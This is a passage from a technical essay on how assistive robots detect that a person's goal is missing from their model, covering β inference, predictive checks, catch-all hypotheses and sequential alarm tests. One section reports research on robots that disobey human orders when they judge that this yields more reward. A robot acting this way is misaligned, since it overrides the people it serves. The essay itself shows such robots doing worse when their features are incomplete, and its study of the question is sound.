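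The integral has no simple exact solution. Bobu and colleagues approximate it with the area under a bell curve centred on u*, a standard technique called the Laplace approximation. The curve has height exp(−βλ‖u*‖²), and its width in each of the k dimensions of the push shrinks in proportion to 1/√β. Taking logarithms gives

log P(u | β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + terms that do not contain β

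A larger β makes wasted effort less likely, which lowers the first term, but it also concentrates the probability near u*, which raises the second. The two effects balance where the slope is zero, at λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = k/(2β). Solving for β gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The 2018 paper has the same formula without λ. Suppose, for an example with k = 2 and λ = 1, that a push can go down or sideways, that the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and that only the downward part of a push affects it. Then u* is just the downward part, and the difference in the formula is the square of the sideways part:

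| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 down, 4 sideways | 25 | 9 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 down, 0.4 sideways | 0.25 | 0.09 | 6.25 |

The nearly straight push gets a β̂ 64 times higher than the mostly sideways one, as it should. The push in the bottom row has the same direction as the one above it and a tenth of the force, but it gets the highest β̂. The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so a gentle push can look well explained in almost any direction. This does limited damage because a gentle push also changes the features less, so the robot learns less from it.

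### How confidence scales the learning step

The robot still has to turn β̂ into a decision about how much to learn. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the known features can explain the push and 0 if they can't. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, computed β̂ for each, and fitted one distribution to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. When a new push arrives, the robot uses Bayes' rule to convert its β̂ into a probability that E = 1, starting from a prior of 50%. Since λ multiplies every β̂ by the same factor, its value doesn't affect this step as long as the robot uses the same λ as the researchers did in the fitting.

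The learning rule then becomes

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

w = P(E = 1 | β̂) × L₁ ÷ [P(E = 1 | β̂) × L₁ + P(E = 0 | β̂) × L₀]

Here L₁ is the likelihood of the observed change in features if the person was pursuing the objective with the new weights, and L₀ is its likelihood if the features varied randomly around those of the planned path. Because L₁ depends on the new weights, they appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically.

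Suppose that a β̂ of 0.0625 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones. The probability that E = 1 is then 10%, and if L₁ and L₀ are equal, w is 0.1. With α = 0.1 and a push that lowers the total distance to the table by 2, the ordinary rule would raise the table weight by 0.2, while the scaled rule would raise it by only 0.02. If the nearly straight push, with its β̂ of 4, had a 95% probability of being explained, the scaled rule would raise the weight by 0.19.

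People often change more than one feature by accident when they push the robot, so it computes β̂ separately for each known feature. It can then learn from the part of a push that fits one feature and mostly disregard a side effect on another. The random variation behind L₀ needs careful tuning, and Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set it. If it is much too wide or much too narrow, L₀ falls to almost zero, w goes to 1, and the robot learns from everything again.

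When its confidence is low, a robot that scales its learning this way learns little from the push and carries on with its task, without signaling that something is missing from its hypothesis space. This is only one of several possible responses.

### Tests with people pushing the arm

To obtain the labelled pushes, the researchers recruited 12 people who had not given demonstrations and asked each to change one thing as the arm carried a cup: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards the researchers computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about various subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained depending on the subset.

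The average β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed more efficiently than others. Bobu and colleagues compare only averages and do not report how often β̂ would misclassify an individual push. They also found that unexplained pushes noticeably changed the known features, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something unintended from them.

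Another 12 participants then corrected a robot that learned as they pushed it. The robot used the ordinary rule in some trials and the scaled rule in others. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the faulty path and the desired one before each task, so that everyone was teaching the same objective. In the tasks with a missing feature, participants also had to correct any unwanted changes their earlier pushes had caused.

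The main measure was regret, here the difference in feature values between the ideal path and the one the robot took. Regret was significantly lower with the scaled rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). The researchers also measured how far the weights moved during learning, because they move farther when the robot learns something wrong and then has to unlearn it. The scaled rule shortened this distance when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025) and made no significant difference otherwise (p = 0.1584).

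In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the scaled rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not find that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or better understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). The degrees of freedom that the paper gives for the first result would imply a p-value of about 0.02, which is higher but still below the usual 5% threshold. It isn't surprising that the other two ratings did not improve, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to keep the cup upright, however it treats the pushes.

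The study's conditions were favourable. The missing features, height above the table and the angle of the cup, were among those that people had corrected in the earlier experiment, so the researchers had already seen what unexplained pushes of these kinds look like. The objects also stayed in the same places throughout. The study did not test preferences that nobody had anticipated, which could produce a different pattern of pushes.

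### Later tests and refinements

The scaled rule lowers regret when a feature is missing, but it may slow learning when none is. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested the rule with twelve people who taught a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup. The robot knew all the relevant features. The scaled rule led to higher regret and longer correction times than StROL, a method that trains its learning rule in advance on simulated people and likely preferences. Some participants using the scaled rule gave up after a few corrections. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that ignores poorly aligned pushes may learn nothing from a very erratic person.

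Their study doesn't show that the caution was responsible. StROL had prior information about which objectives were likely, including the objectives of two of the three tasks, and another baseline, which updates only one feature at a time, also did worse than StROL. The participants did not try the ordinary rule, so the only direct comparison of the ordinary and scaled rules with real users is still the one from Bobu and colleagues.

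β̂ may also be low because the robot has the relevant feature but learned it badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a robot learned to keep away from a laptop in one position before the laptop was moved. When a person pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position, no known feature responded there, so β̂ was low. The program then shifted the planned and corrected paths back to the laptop's old position and computed a second confidence. With the paths shifted, the correction reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, and confidence was high. The robot therefore treated the feature as belonging to the laptop and moved it to the laptop's new position. The robot treats a feature as missing and asks for new data only if no shifted feature explains the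 push. The threshold between low and high confidence still has to be tuned beforehand.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with a separate one for each feature. Suppose a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, which means its weight is near zero, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, which means its β is near zero. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations, so the robot cannot tell from them which explanation is right. Instead, it looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them, and asks about those. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature led to further demonstrations that improved the learned reward, while only asking for more demonstrations made it slightly worse. The method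 assumes that the robot has a list of all the relevant features, so it can find a feature the person neglected but not one missing from the list.

The timing of a correction is another source of evidence that β̂ leaves out. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn from both each correction and the robot's behaviour before it. The earlier behaviour was particularly useful for predicting when people would step in, while the corrections were particularly useful for inferring their goals. The candidate goals were points on a fixed grid, so the experiment did not test whether timing could reveal a goal outside that grid.

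## Checking the whole model against the person's behaviour

Inferring β is one way for an assistant to detect that none of its objectives explains a person's behaviour. Statisticians use a more general method, comparing the real behaviour with behaviour simulated from the model, which works for any model that can generate simulated data. If the real behaviour is very unusual among the simulations, something in the model is wrong, though not necessarily the list of objectives.

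### Estimation and criticism

The statistician George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that scientific learning alternates between estimation and criticism, and that a model splits into one part for each. For an assistant, the split is

P(behaviour, θ) = P(θ | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

The first factor on the right is the posterior, which is used for estimation. The second is the probability that the whole model, including the prior, assigned to the behaviour before it happened. This probability is the denominator in Bayes' rule. An assistant that only updates its beliefs computes it and then discards it.

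In the running example, the denominator after five steps toward C is about one in 6.3 million. That doesn't prove much by itself, because any particular long sequence is improbable. If a person who wants A takes twenty steps in exactly the proportions that goal A predicts, the sequence has a probability of only about one in 1.4 million under goal A. The denominator must therefore be compared with something. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) uses the probability that the model would generate data at least as improbable as the data observed.

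The least probable sequences in the example consist entirely of steps toward C or away from everything. Such a step has a probability of 10% under goal A and 4% under goal B, so five in a row have a probability of 0.00001 under A and 0.0000001 under B. With a prior of 50% on each goal, the check gives about 0.000005, or one in 200,000. Bailey and Box hold that the posterior is worth using only after the model has passed checks like this, so an assistant that followed their advice would not act on its 99% belief in A.

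### Simulating from the fitted model

Box's check draws its simulated people from the prior, so half of them want B even though the assistant has by now almost ruled B out. The check is also hard to use when the prior is vague. Bailey and Box acknowledge that some of their checks can't be carried out formally if the prior contains almost no information.

The alternative is a posterior predictive check, which simulates from the posterior. Rubin (1984) argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* that Bayesians should add such calculations to their tools. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, credit him with the formal definition. They extended the check by letting the measure of misfit, which they call a discrepancy, depend on θ as well as on the data.

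To carry one out, the assistant draws an objective θ from its posterior and simulates a person who has that objective. It calculates the discrepancy D for both the simulated behaviour and the real behaviour, using the same θ, and repeats this many times. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulation fits at least as badly as the real behaviour:

p = P( D(simulated behaviour, θ) ≥ D(real behaviour, θ) | real behaviour )

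In the example, let D be the total log loss of the five steps. The assistant draws A in 99% of the repetitions, and a simulated person who wants A makes five moves as improbable as the real ones with probability 0.00001, so the p-value is also about 0.00001. Ordinary slips are less likely to fail the check. If someone takes three steps toward A and two toward C, a person who wants A would take at least two of the five steps toward C or away about 8% of the time.

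*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) explains that passing a check means only that the data are consistent with the model. The demonstrators who avoided the laptop only by coincidence would have passed such a check.

### Using the same behaviour twice

A posterior predictive check tests the model on the same behaviour used to fit it. This makes the check too lenient, because fitting has already adjusted the model to match that behaviour.

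In an extreme case, the check can never reject the model. Suppose an assistant believes that a person has a habitual route of five steps and follows it at each step with a probability of 80%, otherwise moving in one of the other three directions at random. It initially considers all 1,024 possible routes equally likely. The discrepancy is the number of steps that depart from the habitual route. After watching one walk, the assistant favours routes close to that walk. The p-value is 66% whichever walk it watches, because the hypothesis space contains a good explanation for every possible walk.

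Gelman and colleagues give a less extreme example, with 250 observations and a model that has 200 adjustable parameters. The misfit between the data and the best-fitting version of the model is 80, compared with an expected 50. In a classical test, that is three standard deviations above the mean. The posterior predictive check allows for much more variation, so the same data are only one standard deviation above the mean. Gelman and colleagues don't regard this as a plain defect, since a misfit of that size may do little harm to the practical conclusions. But an assistant that relied on this check for early warning of a missing objective would miss a signal that the classical test detects.

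The remedy is to test the model on behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. Tran, Ruiz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* when checking how patients or pupils come to receive a treatment. In the route example, the assistant would fit the model to Monday's walk and test it on Tuesday's. If all five of Tuesday's steps differed from Monday's, the probability of such a large difference under the model would be only 0.5%.

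Holding out data leaves fewer observations for fitting the belief and for testing it. If the assistant in the running example fits its belief to the first two steps toward C and tests it on the next three, the p-value rises from 0.00001 to about 0.0009, which is still convincing. The method also assumes that the person has the same objective in both parts of the data. Someone who finishes with A and then goes to B would fail the check even though both goals are on the list.

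The same approach can work for a language model, which has no explicit list of hypotheses to sample from. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, give the model some examples of a task and let it generate many more. A long enough set of generated examples determines one explanation of the task, so it can replace θ. Jesson and colleagues then measure whether real held-out examples fit that explanation worse than fresh examples from the model do.

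### Choosing what to measure

The result of a check depends heavily on which discrepancy is used. Tran and colleagues distinguish omnibus discrepancies, which summarise the overall fit, from targeted ones, which measure one aspect of the data. Total log loss is an omnibus discrepancy and can miss a misfit that a targeted one would catch.

The version of the running example with inferred β shows how. After five steps toward C, the assistant is 99.98% sure that β = 0, so nearly all of its simulated people move at random. Every sequence of five random steps has the same probability, one in 1,024. The real sequence is therefore as probable as the simulated ones, and the p-value based on log loss is almost 100%. The check passes even though the assistant has no idea where the person is going. Using the largest number of steps in any one direction as the discrepancy would reveal the problem, because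 all five of the person's steps went the same way, which happens in only about 0.4% of random walks. Testing on later steps would not have fixed the log-loss check, since all later sequences are also equally probable under random movement.

Several targeted measures are suited to checking a model that infers a person's objective. If the person is walking, for example, an assistant could divide the length of their path so far by their progress toward the most probable goal. Long detours make this ratio high, and simulations of people who do want that goal show how high it usually gets.

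For a robot that shares control, the natural measure is how often the person overrides its help. Suppose that under the fitted model a user opposes a helpful movement 5% of the time, independently at each moment. Four overrides in a row would then have a probability of one in 160,000. The user who wanted the drawer while the robot kept pulling toward the notepad would have produced a long run of overrides. A count of overrides is less useful if the assistant estimates the override rate from the same session, because the estimate will rise to match the count.

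A pattern in the model's errors is a further sign that the model is wrong, because the errors of a correct model should look like noise. Bailey and Box describe a researcher who suspects that the laboratory's temperature affected some measurements, although the model leaves temperature out. The researcher tests whether the model's errors rise or fall with temperature. An assistant could similarly test whether a person's unexpected movements depend on the distance to some object. Such a dependence would also suggest which feature is missing, but the assistant can find it only if it can measure that distance and someone thinks of testing it.

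Even a good overall measure may not show where a model fits badly. Gelman and colleagues checked a model of death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64 and got a p-value of 6.3%, which is not alarming. A plot of the real rates against simulated ones showed that most of the misfit was at the older ages. They recommend such plots whenever they are feasible. For a robot arm, one could plot the person's path over a few dozen simulated ones and look for where it diverges from them.

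Language models can now suggest discrepancies that nobody specified in advance. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads descriptions of a data set and a statistical model, then writes short programs that calculate features of the data that the statistical model might get wrong. Each feature is tested against simulations from the statistical model, which give a p-value. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent tests and a threshold of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail by luck. *CriticAL* therefore divides the threshold by the number of tests.

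Li and colleagues tested this method on artificial data about radon in houses. Radon depended on uranium and on the floor of the house, but the initial model included only uranium. The data also contained two irrelevant variables, county and soil. Of twenty proposed criticisms, five passed the significance test, and four of these identified the missing floor variable. The fifth described an error in the model's range of radon values but not its cause. When a language model criticised the same statistical model without significance tests, the revisions often added every available variable. The missing variable was already among the measurements, as in Bailey and Box's laboratory. A preference that leaves no trace in the robot's sensor data would be much harder to find this way.

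### A hypothesis for everything else

A failed check doesn't provide an alternative to the model, but the model can include one from the start by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed objectives", with its own prior probability. Bayes' rule also requires this hypothesis to assign probabilities to behaviour. The simplest choice is to assume that a person with an unlisted objective acts at random.

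In the running example, let the catch-all have a prior of 5% and divide the rest equally between A and B. Each step toward C has a probability of 0.25 under the catch-all, 0.05 under A and 0.02 under B. After one step, the three products of prior and likelihood are 0.0125, 0.02375 and 0.0095. They add up to 0.04575, so the catch-all's probability is 0.0125 ÷ 0.04575, or about 27%. Further steps raise it quickly:

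| Steps toward C | Goal A | Goal B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 20.8% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 4.2% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 0.5% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.003% | 99.7% |

The exact prior has a limited effect because each step toward C multiplies the odds of the catch-all against A by five. With a prior of only 0.1%, the catch-all's probability would pass 50% after four steps instead of two. If the person walks toward A instead, it falls to 2.9% after one step and 0.03% after five, so including the catch-all does little harm when the list is complete.

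β = 0 predicts these same random movements, and the two methods respond to the same evidence. The catch-all adds a single probability that the list is incomplete, which an assistant can weigh against the downsides of acting and of asking.

### What does an unlisted objective predict?

"None of the above" doesn't predict any particular behaviour, so the catch-all's probability depends on how we assume such a person moves. Random movement is only one possible assumption. Suppose instead that the person picks one of the four directions at random and then keeps to it with a probability of 80% at each step. Two steps toward C now bring the catch-all to 88% instead of 69%, but steps toward A no longer rule it out. After the first few, its probability stays at about 3% however long the person continues, because someone heading for an unlisted place beyond A would walk the same way.

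Philosophers of science have discussed this problem in connection with theories that nobody has thought of yet. Shimony proposed in 1970 that a reasoner should include a catch-all but not give it a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their catch-all contains every probability distribution that the listed hypotheses don't cover, and they leave both its prior τ and the probability x(E) that it gives to the evidence E as unknowns. For the two goals in the example, the belief in A becomes

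P(A | E) = (1 − τ) × ½ × P(E | A) ÷ [(1 − τ) × (½ × P(E | A) + ½ × P(E | B)) + τ × x(E)]

Nobody can calculate x(E), the probability of the observed steps under the catch-all, but the unknowns cancel when we divide the belief in A by the belief in B. After five steps toward C, A is about 98 times as probable as B. The probability of the catch-all itself could be almost anything. Even with τ fixed at 5%, it is zero if x(E) is zero and 99.9997% if x(E) is 1.

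Wenmackers and Romeijn would usually leave out the catch-all hypothesis and state every belief on the condition that the truth is on the list. An assistant would then say that if the person wants either A or B, the probability that they want A is 99%. This is the ordinary posterior with its assumption made explicit. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the assistant brings back the catch-all and gives the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's prior. It then tests the new hypothesis against the evidence already collected. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

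Their example is a food inspector who believes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one, but it would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 inspections. She therefore considers whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, without further tests. An assistant that has stored the five steps toward C could do the same. If someone adds C to the list, with a probability of 0.80 for each step toward it and the same prior as A, C is immediately about a million times as probable as A.

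The philosopher John Earman worried that each new hypothesis would get a smaller share of a shrinking catch-all, until later ones had no real chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this happens only if τ has a definite value. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) raises a different problem. Ordinary Bayesian inference guarantees that predictions approach those of the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list. The open-minded version loses this guarantee because someone could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to the existing data, which is another form of the double use of data. A revised version restores a form of the guarantee.

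The main limitation of open-minded Bayesianism for detection is that it doesn't determine when to look for a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that decision outside their framework, but suggest that a very low probability of the evidence under every listed hypothesis would usually prompt a search. An assistant that follows them therefore still needs something like a predictive check. If it uses random movement as the catch-all hypothesis's prediction, it gets a definite number, but should treat that number as a test of whether the listed goals predict the person's behaviour better than chance, not as a measured frequency of unlisted objectives.

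### Orders that no known objective explains

When people give a robot direct orders, there is a check that needs no assumption about unlisted objectives. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that hears an order at each step and decides whether to carry it out. As with demonstrations and corrections, the objective is a set of feature weights, which the robot infers from the orders with the Boltzmann model. (The β in their paper is the inverse of the one used here, so a high value there means nearly random orders.)

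If the robot's model is right, the robot can do better by disobeying, because people sometimes order the wrong thing and it has learned what they value. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot, acting on the posterior mean of the weights, gets at least as much reward on average as one that obeys every order. They call the difference in reward the autonomy advantage.

The check relies on a robot that uses maximum likelihood, so it acts on the weights that make the orders so far most probable. Suppose it has heard one order. If any weights make the ordered action the best one, multiplying those weights by a large number brings the probability of the order close to 1. The most likely weights must therefore give the order a probability above 50%, which means the ordered action is best under those weights and the robot obeys. (Milli and colleagues cap the size of the weights because they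 would otherwise grow without limit.) The robot refuses a first order only if no weights could make the ordered action the best one.

Milli and colleagues give an example of a dominated order with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the two weights have a positive sum, the third action is best, and if the sum is negative, the first is. The second action ties with the others when the sum is zero and is otherwise never best. A person who orders it may have made a mistake, or may care about something that the robot's two features don't describe.

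If dominated orders are rare, the robot should agree with almost every first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing. Milli and colleagues test for this during a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders. It treats each order as if it were the first, infers weights from that order alone and records whether it would have obeyed. If the share of agreement is below 1 − ε, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise, it starts to act on weights inferred from all the orders. With ε = 0.15, one disagreement in ten would be acceptable, but two would keep the robot obedient.

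In simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered to the person, a robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it would have with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that lacked features did better with the trial period than without it, and robots with a complete set did just as well either way.

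The check has an advantage over β as a warning sign because it doesn't depend on knowing how erratic the person is. A wrong β only rescales the most likely weights and leaves the best action unchanged. If the robot uses the posterior mean instead, a wrong β can change the best action, and the robot's prior may also lead it to refuse an order that some weights would explain. For such a robot, disagreement would be a much less specific sign of missing features.

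The threshold is harder to set when the robot has few features. In the three-action example, if the weights add up to 1, the robot's features are complete and β = 1, a noisy person would still order the middle action about 24% of the time. A robot could allow for this by simulating how many dominated orders to expect, which would make the trial period a predictive check like the others.

Having many features causes the opposite problem. With ten actions and ten features in general position, every action is the best under some set of weights. This holds even if none of the features matter to the person, so a robot could agree with every order during the trial while knowing nothing about what the person values. The simulations removed features from a complete set, which is the case where the check works well. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots extra features so that they err toward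 obedience, but these can also keep the check from detecting that an important feature is missing. The trial also happens only once, so a robot that passes it would not detect that the person later began to want something new.

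## Watching for surprise while the person acts

A monitor checks the model the whole time the assistant is helping, not just during a single trial period. After each step, it compares what the person did with what the assistant predicted, and it raises an alarm once the mismatch is too large to be explained by chance.

### Log loss and the loss to expect

The simplest measure of misfit is the log loss, whose unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Under goal A in the running example, a step toward A costs 0.22 nats, a step toward B costs 2.30, and a step toward C or away from everything costs 3.00. Someone who wants A takes a mixture of these steps, so the average loss to expect is

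0.80 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.10 × 3.00 ≈ 0.71 nats a step

When the person walks toward C, the model's loss is 3.0 nats per step, about four times as high. The comparison is necessary because even a correct model has some loss. For example, if people choose among the four directions at random, a correct model's loss is 1.39 nats per step.

Loss that stays high is much better evidence of a missing objective than a single high-loss step, which proves little. A person who wants A steps toward C or away 10% of the time, so there is an 88% chance of seeing at least one such move in twenty steps. The person may be avoiding a chair or turning to answer someone. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that measures of this kind respond to any observation that was unlikely beforehand, even one that has no bearing on what the observer should believe afterwards.

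### Why the change in belief is the wrong signal

Bayesian surprise, a measure that Itti and Baldi developed, ignores oddities that change nothing. It is the divergence between the beliefs before and after an observation:

Bayesian surprise = sum over θ of new belief in θ × log [ new belief in θ ÷ old belief in θ ]

(*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) puts the two beliefs in the opposite order, which changes the numbers slightly but not the trend.) For the person who walks toward C, the two measures behave very differently. The log loss here is for the assistant's actual prediction, which averages A and B according to its current beliefs:

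| Step toward C | Belief in A afterwards | Log loss | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 3.35 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 86% | 3.18 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 94% | 3.08 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 3.03 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 99% | 3.01 | 0.006 |

By the fifth step, Bayesian surprise is almost zero, although the assistant is predicting as badly as ever. Bayesian surprise equals the log loss of the assistant's prediction minus the average log loss under the separate goals, weighted by the updated beliefs. At the fifth step, that is 3.011 − 3.005, or about 0.006. The subtraction cancels any loss the goals share, as Bayes' rule does, and that shared loss is the sign that the list of goals is incomplete.

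*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes the same weakness in autonomous systems generally. As data accumulate, each new observation changes the beliefs less, so the measure can miss rare but meaningful anomalies. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) proposes a correction that compares the current belief with the belief someone with no prior opinion would form from the latest observation alone. After the five steps, this corrected surprise would be 0.29 for another step toward C and 0.06 for a step toward A, so it no longer fades. But it still depends only on the ratio between the goals' likelihoods. A move with probability 0.01 under A and 0.001 under B would score the same 0.06 as an ordinary step toward A, so log loss is the better basis for an alarm.

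### When to raise the alarm

The most direct rule averages the loss over a moving window and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the assistant has settled on A and raises an alarm when the average over the last three steps exceeds 2.25 nats. The average exceeds this threshold only if none of the three steps was toward A. The person walking toward C triggers the alarm at the third step, and a person who wants A triggers a false alarm once every 155 steps on average.

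The window discards everything older than three steps. If a person zigzags, repeatedly taking two steps toward C and then one toward A, every window contains a step toward A and the alarm never sounds. Some versions of the rule also estimate the normal loss from the window itself. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these as a baseline. It subtracts the window's average from the latest error and divides by the window's standard deviation. With a window of ten steps, a person who turns from A toward C would score 3 on the first step, 2 on the second and only 1 on the fifth, because the higher errors soon become part of the estimate of normal loss.

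The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. It needs an alternative to compare the model with, and random choice will do:

new total = max(0, old total + log [ P(step | random choice) ÷ P(step | goal A) ])

A step toward C or away adds 1.61 to the total, a step toward B adds 0.92, and a step toward A subtracts 1.16. With an alarm threshold of log 100, about 4.6, three steps toward C trigger the alarm. The zigzagging person triggers it at the fifth step. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long stretch of good behaviour does not delay a later alarm. If someone takes twenty steps toward A before turning toward C, three steps toward C still trigger the alarm. Without the floor, it would take 18.

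Guo, Banerjee and colleagues explain that a threshold of log(1/α) keeps the average time to a false alarm at or above 1/α steps, here 100. If the distributions of behaviour before and after the change are known, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. But a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance that this ever happens. It starts once, has no floor, and compares random choice with whichever listed goal fits best:

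R = P(all steps so far | random choice) ÷ highest P(all steps so far | θ) among the listed goals

For the person walking toward C, R is 5 after one step, 25 after two and 125 after three. The assistant raises an alarm when R reaches 1/α. With α = 1%, that threshold is 100, so the alarm comes at the third step. If the person wants one of the listed goals, the chance that R ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the assistant watches.

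This guarantee follows from an inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with one coin and bets against goal A at every step. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by the step's probability under random choice divided by its probability under A. If the person wants A, the average multiplier is 0.80 × 0.3125 + 0.10 × 2.5 + 0.10 × 5 = 1, so the bets are fair. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states the inequality this way: in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half. The chance of ever having a hundred coins is at most 1%. Because R uses the best-fitting goal, it never exceeds the gambler's fortune, so the same limit applies to it.

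| Rule | Steps to alarm, straight toward C | Steps toward C to alarm, after twenty toward A | False alarms if the person wants A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step window | 3 | 3 | One per 155 steps on average |
| Cumulative sum | 3 | 3 | At most one per 100 steps on average |
| Anytime-valid ratio | 3 | 18 | At most a 1% chance, ever |

The ratio's stronger guarantee makes it slow to respond after a long good stretch. An assistant can reduce the delay by restarting the test with each new task. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% over ten tasks, it would use a threshold of 1,000 for each, which the ratio reaches after five steps toward C.

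In all tests of this kind, more certainty adds fairly little delay, because the delay is roughly log(1/α) divided by the average log ratio per step. Cutting α from 1% to 0.01% raises the delay in the example from three steps to six. The limit of 1/α is also somewhat higher than necessary, since R usually overshoots it, as in the example, where R reaches 125 and the limit is 100. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower limit can be enough if the observer sets a maximum number of steps in advance.

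### When the human model is slightly wrong

The 1% guarantee assumes that a person with a listed goal behaves exactly as the human model predicts. Someone who wants A but is more erratic than the assistant assumes, with a β of ½ instead of 1, steps toward A 54% of the time instead of 80%. The test comparing random choice with goal A then has an almost 90% chance of raising a false alarm at some point. The alarm is false because the list of goals is complete, although the test has correctly detected that the model's β is wrong.

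For this reason, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, consider it uninformative to monitor a single model learned from data. Such a model is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm is expected. They instead monitor a set of models and raise an alarm only if none of them can account for the behaviour. In the running example, the assistant could allow any β between ½ and 2. A step toward C then has probability at most 0.135 under goal A, so R grows by a factor of only 1.85 per step and takes eight steps to pass 100. If the assistant also allowed β = 0, random choice would be one of the models under test and R could never exceed 1. A robot that infers β over its full range therefore needs to monitor β itself.

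Detection also depends on the alternative compared with goal A, which here is random choice. Suppose an unlisted goal lies close to A, and a person heading for it takes 70% of their steps toward A and 30% toward C, in no particular order. Goal A predicts only 5% toward C, but random choice describes this person's steps even worse than goal A does. The average log ratio is 0.7 × (−1.16) + 0.3 × 1.61 = −0.33, so R tends to shrink and has less than a 20% chance of ever reaching 100. The user who wanted the drawer next to the notepad could have gone undetected in the same way until they turned.

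Kurečka and colleagues deal with this by dividing their monitor's initial stake among 300 betting rules, so that the rules that predict the behaviour well come to dominate the total. Their example is a simulated walker on a line of 13 cells. According to the model, a move in the intended direction succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. A wind that the model omits makes the true figures 95% to the right and 55% to the left. When the walker tries to go left nine times out of ten, a monitor given the wind's effect in advance needs about 130 steps to raise the alarm. One that learns the error separately for each cell and move needs about 2,100, and one that uses only the probability of each outcome needs about 1,200. Their own monitor also uses the walker's position, and needs about 350.

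When the walker chooses left and right equally often, the monitor that uses only probabilities can't detect the wind. Moves the model assigns a 25% probability happen 25% of the time overall, because the errors in the two directions cancel out. For the same reason, a person's average log loss could look normal while their movements lean consistently toward something missing from the assistant's model.

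In tests on 925 pairings of an environment with an accurate or faulty model, false alarms stayed below the 5% limit wherever the model was accurate. The new monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor detected a fault, while two older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. However, the environments were standard benchmarks and grid worlds with no people in them.

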